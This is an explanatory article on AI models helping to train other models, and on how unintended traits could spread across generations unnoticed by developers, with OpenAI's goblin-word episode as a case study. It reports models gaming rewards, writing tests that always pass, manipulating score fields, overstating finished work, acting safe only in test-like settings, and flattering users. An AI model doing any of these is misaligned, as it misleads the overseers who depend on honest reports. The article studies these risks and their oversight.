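# Automated AI research and the risk that developers lose track of what their training runs produce

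## How models help to train other models

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make them now use existing models for a growing part of that training. An existing model may write the examples a new one learns from, mark its answers, fix the code that runs the training, or draft the report on the results. Using AI systems to develop AI systems is called AI research automation. Whether people or models do the work, the developer still has to be able to say what went into any training run, what the scoring rewarded, what came out, and who checked it.

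When people wrote the examples and marked the answers, at least one person had seen each item. Once models do both, a company can hold a complete record of a run that nobody has read. An invented case makes it easier to see where this happens. A phone company wants a model that answers customers' questions about bills, contracts and faults, and a developer builds one from the beginning. (Most developers would adapt an existing model, but that skips the first stage.)

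### Base training

Training starts with text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the correct tokens a higher probability. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. It may follow a customer's question about a late bill with four more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

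Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes this stage in detail. The team trained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. It used no text from language models at this stage and tried to remove AI-written text from the collected data. Models still helped to select and label the data. For some websites, a language model picked out the passages worth keeping and was allowed to delete text but not add any. Language models also judged quality and labelled topics in the harder cases. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family identified documents with nearly the same content so that the team could remove most of the copies. People labelled samples, and their labels helped to train the automatic judges that assessed the rest.

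A filter of this kind determines which text the new model is never trained on, although it adds no text of its own. At 30 trillion tokens, no staff could review its decisions one by one.

*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that gives models a larger role at this stage. It uses models to build very large numbers of instruction-and-answer pairs from questions and requests that real users wrote. A large model, Meta's Llama 3.3, first produces sample outputs for each step. Smaller models learn to imitate those outputs and then carry out the step in bulk, and a judge model discards the weaker pairs. Training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation.

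At this stage, an employee at the phone company would once have gone through the old help pages and removed the ones about discontinued tariffs, but a model may now do this.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing code and running experiments. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

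To train a model, a phone company's best support staff might once have written two thousand example answers. Today they might write fifty, a model might produce fifty thousand more in the same style, and a second model might discard the bad ones. The staff would then have read about a thousandth of the answers the new model learns from.

Much depends on how developers decide which responses to discard. When a question has a correct answer, a simple rule or a human marker can check responses against it, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains. Otherwise, developers commonly use a reward model, a model that has learned to predict how good a response is. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) uses a stricter filter that breaks an answer into separate claims and compares each with a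 source document. For example, if an answer tells a customer that the contract ends in March and that leaving then costs nothing, the filter checks both claims against the contract.

A model can also learn from its own writing. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a model trains on reasoning it produced. In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student, but it sees extra text when acting as the teacher. The developer could show the support model the full refund policy, save its answers, and then train it to give the same answers without seeing the policy. Microsoft AI, which ruled out distillation from other companies' models, lists some form of self-distillation among the things that kept its later training going.

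### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward signal.

A program can often check results in mathematics and code directly. In the older method for judging quality or tone, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and that model then scores the rollouts. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* calls this a standard step, so using a model in place of human judgement is not new. Developers can now leave people out of the comparison too. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* cites work in which AI feedback replaces human preference labels,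 and other work in which a model scores its own outputs.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out how a judge model can do the scoring. The model in training writes several answers to each instruction, and the judge grades every one. The reward is an average over all the scores the judge might have given:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a possible score and p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to it. If the judge puts 50% on a score of 8, 30% on 7 and 20% on 9, the reward is 7.9. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares the answers to the same instruction. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With about 117,000 instructions and eight answers to each, the judge would mark more than 900,000 answers in a single pass through the data. A judge that reasons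 before it marks can use at least as much computing power as the model in training.

A supervisor at a phone company used to listen to calls and grade them herself. Now that the company is training a model to handle calls, she writes a page of grading instructions, a judge model grades every rollout, and she sees only a chart of the rising scores.

Developers train most assistants on several scores at once. OpenAI scores whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, among other things, and it notes that the relative weights of these scores shape the model's behaviour. In the simplest arrangement the total is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one score and each w is its weight. A developer can know every score in the total and still misjudge which behaviour the total rewards.

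### Evaluation and release

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests the promising ones. A held-out test is one that the developer keeps from whoever trains the model, to see whether an improvement is real. A behavioural audit is a broader search for unwanted behaviour that puts the model through many varied situations. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran test sets for skills and personality, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model, and a trial with a small number of users. Microsoft AI had internal and independent testers try to provoke harmful answers, which is known as red teaming.

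Models can also do much of the testing. One can write the test questions, another can play the customer, and either can grade the transcript afterwards. A phone company's manager who might have spent an afternoon posing as a caller with a wrong bill now gets a table of pass rates from ten thousand simulated calls. The table covers far more cases than the manager could have tried in an afternoon, but the manager may never read any of the calls.

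### Code, experiments and reports

Every training run involves a good deal of ordinary research work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It describes how AI could help with all four, from suggesting hypotheses to monitoring a large run for signs of failure.

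Writing code is the most familiar way that models help to train other models. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agents write much of the code while engineers direct and review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. This matters for training because code produces the reward signal. If the phone company's scoring script reads the wrong column of the price list, every answer about prices gets the wrong score. Engineers used to write and check such scripts, but now an agent may write one and a second agent may check it.

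Models have also begun to help monitor training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the team building that coding agent used early versions of it to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules to count things such as clarifying questions and signs of user approval. It then ran them over all the session logs and reported its conclusion. This is a sensible way to analyze so many logs, but the model chose what to count, and anyone who reads only the conclusion is trusting that choice.

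A model that helps train another may be new. Companies often use new models for research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A researcher may therefore be reading a report from a model that few people outside the company have tried.

### Three ways of losing track

Suppose the finished support model starts promising refunds that the phone company does not give. The developer may have missed any of three things.

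Developers can lose track of what the training data contains. For example, a few hundred of fifty thousand model-written answers might describe last year's refund policy. Anyone could search the saved files, but nobody would know to look for the outdated answers.

Even when the training data are sound, a developer may not know what the training rewards. For example, a model that grades customer-service answers may be instructed to reward accuracy and helpfulness but in practice give its highest marks to answers that please the customer, such as offers of a refund. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes,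 each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The remaining possibility is that the developer did not know how the finished model behaves. The model might give refunds only after a customer's tenth angry message, when every test call ended after three messages. OpenAI also had this problem with the GPT-4o update. It had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the test scores and the user trial looked good, so the company released the update. It began to withdraw it three days later.

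Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A developer could read every training example and still be surprised by the model, since it may learn a general habit from examples that look harmless individually. Thorough testing could reveal the refunds without showing what caused them.

Drift is a change in a model's behaviour, across training steps or model generations, that its developers did not intend. The more common phrase "model drift" has another meaning. A glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center uses it for changes in performance caused by changing conditions in the world. Misalignment is behaviour or aims that conflict with what the developers intended. A customer support model whose greetings get slightly longer with each version has drifted, but hardly anyone would call it misaligned. "Misaligned" would fit much better if the model started making false promises about money.

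Chan and colleagues say that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. They define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. More automation could widen the gap, because agents produce more code and experiments for people to review. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave long logs of what they did, which human researchers seldom do, and researchers could use the time they save on coding for checking.

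### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

All of this is partial automation. CSET uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field, from a researcher asking a chatbot to fix one line of code to a team of agents working for a week. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own successors with little or no human work. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 distinguishes between the two. Agents write and run code, carry out experiments and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic likewise says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, and that its models remain much weaker than people at choosing goals.

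People at the phone company and its developer made the large decisions too. They chose to build the model, wrote the marking instructions and approved the release, but they still missed the refunds. This kind of drift can happen with no more automation than that, whether or not small errors also build up from one model to the next. At Anthropic, engineers now merge far more code than they did before agents, and human review of that code has already become a bottleneck.

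## The argument that unintended behaviour can build up unseen

The worry about drift across model generations rests on five premises:

1. Current models have some traits that their developers did not intend.
2. The outputs of current models help to shape later models.
3. Training copies some of those traits into the next model and makes some of them more common.
4. The developers' checks miss some of the traits.
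5. As models take over more of the work, the checks come to depend on models too.

If all five premises hold, a fault can become more common from one model to the next while everyone responsible believes nothing is wrong. The premises don't establish how fast this would happen, or whether it would happen to any trait that matters.

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) makes a version of this argument. In one of its three possible futures, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could then compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It adds that developers may not manage to build the tools needed to understand "which trendline we are actually on". The same passage allows for the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that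 people have missed, or have the sense to stop. Anthropic says that how alignment turns out in this future is among the things it is least certain about.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has put the problem into equations, but parts of the argument are older. The group cites Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, in which people gradually lose the ability to measure whether AI systems are doing what they want, and Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which argues that uncooperative systems would probably spread better than cooperative ones.

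A misaligned agent might also alter its successor on purpose. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers this case and assumes a highly capable system that hides its aims from the developer. None of the five premises requires such a system, and a model with no aims could still pass on unintended behaviour.

### A toy calculation

Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs shows some unwanted trait. Training the next model on those outputs multiplies the share by a, and screening removes a fraction s of the affected outputs. The share in the next model is then

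p′ = a(1 − s)p

The numbers that follow are invented, and the formula works only while the trait is rare.

Suppose one in a thousand of the phone company's model-written answers promises a refund that does not exist (p = 0.1%). Customers like these answers and the judge model scores them highly, so training triples their share (a = 3). Screening catches half of them (s = 50%). Each round then multiplies the share by 1.5, and after ten rounds it is about 5.8%. If screening catches 70% instead, each round multiplies the share by 0.9 and the trait slowly disappears.

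The break-even point is s = 1 − 1/a, or two thirds here. A developer who catches 60% of the bad answers might reasonably think the filter is working, but the trait would still grow. Without knowing a, the developer can't tell how much screening is enough.

The formula fails over many rounds. After eighteen rounds at 1.5, it gives an impossible share of 148%. It also holds a and s fixed, although a real developer would change the training and the filters between rounds.

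A test can miss a rare trait, but it is more likely to catch the trait as it becomes more common. If a trait appears in 0.1% of a model's answers, a tester who collects 1,000 independent answers has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. Three rounds later, the trait appears in 0.34% of answers, and the same test has only about a 3% chance of missing it.

A test that can trigger a growing trait will soon reveal it. To go unnoticed for ten rounds, the trait must either appear only in situations that the tests leave out or look acceptable to whoever marks the answers. Testers whose calls all end after three messages will never see refunds that appear only after the tenth message, whether they run a thousand calls or a million. The premise that checks miss some traits therefore depends mostly on gaps in what the tests cover and what the markers recognise as a problem,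 and only a little on bad luck in sampling.

### What makes a trait spread

The best-known earlier research on training models with model output was about quality. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement data set, trained the next generation on that, and repeated this. Rare content disappeared first and the text then degenerated, which the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours in response to one prompt about medieval church architecture.

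The usual reply is that no sensible developer would discard the human data each time. When Shumailov's team kept a tenth of the original text in the training data, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. They proved for a simple linear model that the error then stays below about 1.64 times its first-round value, however many rounds follow. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

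Human data free of the trait would also help in the toy calculation. If a third of each round's examples came from people who never promise false refunds, the growth factor would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the trait would stop spreading.

Model collapse also fits the argument poorly, because training a model on another model's outputs tends to lose rare patterns. A fault in one answer out of a thousand would more likely fade than spread unless something in the training favoured it.

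Reinforcement learning can build up behaviour that the developer did not intend. If the judge gives 9 to answers that promise a refund and 7 to the rest, such promises become more common, whatever the person who wrote the grading instructions intended. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general rule that training selects a pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The developer's intentions influence this selection only through their effect on the scores.

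A model's behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning also affects what the training produces. The research group Geodesic, in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in this kind of training. The more often a model already shows a behaviour, the more chances that behaviour has to earn a reward, and each reward makes it more frequent. This gives inherited habits an advantage. If the example answers from an older model leave the new one slightly inclined to offer refunds, reinforcement learning can strengthen that inclination from the first step.

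Until recently, researchers mostly made such arguments in words. On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offered a mathematical version in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in a training run make a given trait more or less common. The team checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

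The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One of these is reward-seeking, where a model works out what will score well and does that, whether or not the developer wanted it. Reward-seeking can raise scores on every task, while a trick that exploits one faulty scoring script works only on that script's tasks.

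*Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model that suggests the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against task diversity, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking ends up dominant from those where it doesn't.

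If this is right, the multiplier a depends on both the trait and the training mix. A fondness for one odd phrase might grow in one run and fade in the next, while a tendency to please the grader could have a multiplier above 1 in almost every run. The second kind of trait is much more worrying because it could keep growing as developers add new kinds of task.

The experiments so far don't all agree. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four controlled environments and found that models learned several shortcuts, including appearing safe only in test-like situations, overstating how correct their answers were, and manipulating a score field that the environment left exposed. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. Environments chosen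 to study a risk can show that it exists, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in a company's own runs.

Another experiment gave different results on different models. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI used invented documents to teach checkpoints from one long training run that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later checkpoints favoured what the grader would reward more than the earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. One project from a training course cannot overturn the original result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking regardless of the model and tasks.

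Traits can also pass between models in less obvious ways. OpenAI traced a habit of using words for creatures from one model to others. Researchers have transmitted traits through data that looks unrelated to them, and a safe model has become unsafe by repeatedly teaching itself. Even example answers may not be necessary, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports hidden traits passing through a judge's scores.

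### What the checks catch

The argument that checks will fall behind usually starts with how much text AI researchers would produce. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines ten thousand automated researchers that each produce a thousand tokens a second, or together about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about a hundred million words a day. The output would be about ten thousand times what they could read, and on current trends in computing power that ratio would reach a million within four years.

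This gap matters less than it seems for traits like the one in the toy calculation. To have a 95% chance of seeing a trait that appears in 0.1% of outputs, a reader needs to check about 3,000 outputs at random, whether there are a million in total or a trillion. Volume is a much bigger problem when a fault occurs only once, such as a single wrong edit to a scoring script, because random reading will almost certainly miss it. Sampling also fails when a fault can't be seen in any single output, such as a slight tendency towards flattery that shows up only in the average.

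Lermen's point about complacency is harder to answer. When the first few rounds of an automated process turn out to be sound, people check later rounds less carefully, and researchers have documented this well in other kinds of automation. A reviewer who has approved two hundred good experiment reports in a row is unlikely to read the next one as closely as the first.

If people can't or won't read enough, models have to read and summarize for them. Lermen objects that this requires a reliable, aligned overseer, which alignment research has yet to produce. He also expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because a program can easily score a coding benchmark and there is no comparable score for honesty.

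Companies already rely on models for some of these judgements. Anthropic publishes figures on how often its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeds at what its engineers ask, and a Claude judge decides which sessions count as successes. If the agent tends to overstate what it has finished and the judge tends to accept those claims, the reported success rate will rise and the chart will not show the problem.

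Shared blind spots between checks could make an unintended trait grow rather than shrink over rounds of training. As a toy example, suppose a developer runs two checks that each catch half of the bad answers. If the checks fail independently, a quarter of the bad answers get through, and a trait that training would otherwise triple each round shrinks by a quarter. If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, half get through and the trait grows by 50% each round.

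Still, a model can catch what people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, in code written by skilled engineers, and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. This is a good reason to add a model reviewer to human review, but a weaker reason to rely on the model alone, since about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through.

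### EleutherAI's simulation

EleutherAI has used a simulation to try to work out whether unintended behaviour might spread faster than checks can catch it. The simulation divides the work AI does to build more AI into two pools. Uncooperative work is work that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and that tends to produce more of the same in successor systems. Cooperative work would pass the audit and tends to produce more work that passes.

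Four things drive the result:

- Leakage, meaning uncooperative behaviour that cooperative systems and people produce by accident.
- The rate at which uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work.
- The contest between monitoring and evasion. Monitoring improves with human and cooperative effort, while new blind spots appear as AI systems do more, and uncooperative work adds others deliberately.
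- The speed at which developers fix the problems they have found.

In simplified form, the new uncooperative work at each step is

(1 − f)(L + ku)

where u is the current uncooperative share, k is its relative rate of reproduction, L is the leakage and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. This resembles the toy formula, with f in place of the screening rate s and k in place of the multiplier a. The difference is L, a steady supply of new faults.

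EleutherAI's central estimate sets k at 1, so uncooperative work has no advantage in reproducing itself. Without leakage, any amount of fixing would shrink its share, but leakage keeps adding more. In a hypothetical example, if 90% of a trait survives each round and each round adds half a percentage point, the share settles at 5%, regardless of where it started.

The simulation begins with 5% of AI work uncooperative and about half of that visible to developers. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at around 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, but admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary. The share crosses that line about 1.4 years after AI systems start contributing as much to AI development as people do. A better starting point doesn't change the level the share eventually reaches.

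Three other changes would each keep the uncooperative share of the work below 10%: halving leakage, tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast. Even extremely fast repair would leave about 8% of the work uncooperative, because developers can fix only the problems they have seen. When EleutherAI ran the simulation many times with different plausible values, 35% of the runs ended well.

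EleutherAI bases its starting point on misbehaviour that companies have measured, and these figures depend heavily on its assumption that all of that misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this is not true today, but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads in this way, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%. For example, when a coding agent skips a test and claims to have run it, that does not make the next model do the same unless the transcript ends up in the training data or a scorer rewards the behaviour.

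The simulation also keeps human effort, leakage and the share of resources spent on safety constant, although companies that saw misbehaviour rising would presumably spend more on stopping it. EleutherAI says that only weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments support several of the most important values. The simulation is more useful for identifying which quantities matter, such as how much misbehaviour passes to successors, than for predicting a percentage.

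These results also bear on Anthropic's worry that developers may not know which trend they are on. Suppose developers look at observable misbehaviour at the point where AI systems and people contribute equally. The chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if that misbehaviour is no higher than today, and falls to 29% if it is higher. Observed misbehaviour is therefore informative, but only weakly. EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every good run in the sample there was a bad run that looked nearly the same from outside.

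A sudden rise in misbehaviour would be easier to notice than a gradual one. EleutherAI compared its simulation with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one generation of AI researchers turns sharply against its developers. In the simulation, a jump like that produced a visible bump in observed misbehaviour, whereas a gradual rise to the same level left no obvious sign. The bump appeared because the new systems needed time to develop ways of avoiding detection. But to produce this comparison, EleutherAI had to assume that developers see only about 7% of misbehaviour, far below the 30% it considers the lowest plausible figure.

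### People select and correct between generations

The main objection to the whole argument is that people supervise the development of each new model. They decide which checkpoint to release, retrain a model when it misbehaves, and can return to an older version, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Faults also pass from version to version in ordinary software, but they rarely grow without limit because users complain and engineers fix them.

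This is a strong reply for traits that users can see. The toy calculation supports it, since a trait becomes easier to find as it spreads. EleutherAI's simulation already includes correction, and some of its runs end well because the correction works.

The objection is weaker when people select for the wrong thing. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, carry forward those whose actions earn a reward, and drop the rest. People may build such a loop but leave the judging of each case to an automated scorer that checks only whether the agent finished the task. The scorer then rewards finishing the task even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

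Choosing between finished checkpoints can go wrong in the same way. In the experiments on capability-seeking training, the normal score sometimes rose while a hidden shortcut spread. A developer who picked the best-scoring checkpoint from such a run could well have picked one that used the shortcut more. The GPT-4o update also had good scores when OpenAI chose to release it. In the toy calculation, human selection can raise the multiplier a as well as the screening rate s.

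The strength of the objection also depends on how much checking people still do. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, says that research still gets stuck where "the models can't check themselves well enough". Schulman was explaining why AI progress has not become explosive, but the same bottleneck keeps people involved in the checking. This supports the objection for now, but the support would weaken as models got better at checking, or if companies decided that the models were good enough.

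EleutherAI looked at Anthropic's published model reports and found that newer audits turned up more misbehaviour in the same older models. The people correcting those models at the time had therefore missed some of it. EleutherAI proposes that developers keep old models, old audits and samples of the models' work, so that they can run new audits on old models and old audits on new ones. If audits kept improving but stopped finding new faults in old models, that would be good evidence that people had found most of the faults.

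## OpenAI's creature words: a habit that passed between models

One commercial case matches much of this argument. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of using the word "goblin" that grew over several releases of the company's GPT-5 models. The habit then appeared in GPT-5.5, which never offered users the feature that OpenAI blames for it.

The first clear sign of the habit came after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

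That is understandable, because a rare word can still be rare after a large percentage rise. If one answer in ten thousand had mentioned a goblin before the launch (an invented figure), a 175% rise would make it only 2.75 in ten thousand.

A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality for the model, and each choice added a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's question. The Nerdy prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who would undercut pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

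OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but mentions of goblins also seemed to increase with each release, so the company suspected that training was contributing.

### The reward that favoured goblins

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers generated during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how the reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they had scored answers to the same task containing neither word.

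Suppose the model wrote twenty answers to a question about vaccines and four of them mentioned goblins. If a reward signal gave those four an average of 7.6 and the other sixteen an average of 7.1, it favoured the goblin answers by half a point. The comparison has to stay within one task, since goblin answers could otherwise score well only because questions about fantasy games are easy to answer.

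The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, compared with about half for a signal with no preference. The percentage measures how widespread the preference was, but not how strong it was.

The comparison also doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness around it. The effect on the model's habits is much the same either way, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't affect the score.

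People chose to offer the personality and designed this reward for it. An ordinary product decision was enough to start the habit. The case shows how a habit can spread through training, but it provides little evidence about what happens when agents run the research.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions in ChatGPT came from answers without it. The company tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, to see whether the style was transferring. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

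For example, mentions of goblins might rise from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.2 to 0.6 per thousand without it. Both rates have tripled, but almost anyone looking at the totals would conclude that the problem was limited to the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI inferred from this that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's behaviour in general. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would a separate cause that raised both rates together, such as a batch of example answers that already mentioned goblins.

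In the released models, goblin mentions changed unevenly across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 they rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the habit had spread in equal proportion everywhere, these numbers would be similar. But they come from live use, where people who pick different personalities probably ask for different things, so they don't contradict what OpenAI saw in training. They suggest that the other personalities' prompts affected how much of the habit users saw.

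Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They trained copies of two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Alibaba's Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the other prompts. When the training prompt described a more distinct character, which the team calls Playful Mentor, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between the two rates.

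The team repeated this with four behaviours and fifteen training prompts, producing 120 trained models. Before each training run, they measured how far the prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The behaviour tended to spread less when the prompt moved this activity further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

This does not quite fit OpenAI's explanation, because Nerdy is a distinct character too and its goblins spread beyond it. But Zhao's team taught the goblins by supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's began with a reward. In a reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper, a different behaviour spread very widely. Qwen3-4B learned, under a prompt about being a programmer, to cheat on coding tasks by writing its own test that always passed. It cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt and about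 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

Earlier training can also make a habit harder to confine to one prompt. The researchers first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to flatter users under other prompts. The flattery was 7.4 percentage points more common under its own prompt than elsewhere, compared with 20.7 points without the goblin training. A commercial model goes through many rounds of training, so its habits may be harder to confine than those of a model trained fresh in a laboratory.

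### How GPT-5.5 got the habit

Spread within one model does not explain how a later model came to have the same habit. For that, OpenAI proposes a loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Goblins become more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers reuse rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
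5. The model that learns from those examples uses the word even more readily.

After the fourth step, the habit can continue without the reward. A model that imitates the examples learns that mentioning goblins is part of a good answer, and its own rollouts can supply the next set of examples. In the toy calculation, the Nerdy reward would raise the multiplier a, while the screening rate s was close to zero because nobody was screening for goblins.

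GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers out of the comparison. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It later found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

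Finding goblins in the training data does not show how much the data contributed to the habit. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the Nerdy reward still in place, since OpenAI had not yet identified it as the problem. In that case, the model could have learned the habit directly from the reward. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the creature examples by training two copies of the model that differed only in whether those examples were included, but it reports no such experiment.

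OpenAI measured how often the words appeared, which answers the reward preferred, how the two rates rose during training, and whether the words were in the fine-tuning data. It offers the feedback loop as an explanation of how those findings fit together, but says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states outright that a feedback loop spread the habit. The loop is probably at least part of the answer, but its last step has the least direct evidence.

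### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. Nerdy answers had contained two thirds of those mentions, so retiring the personality could cause a large drop even if the model hadn't changed. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and when chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex system prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The programmer Willison (2026) posted the wording on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its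 explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes an Ars Technica report that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

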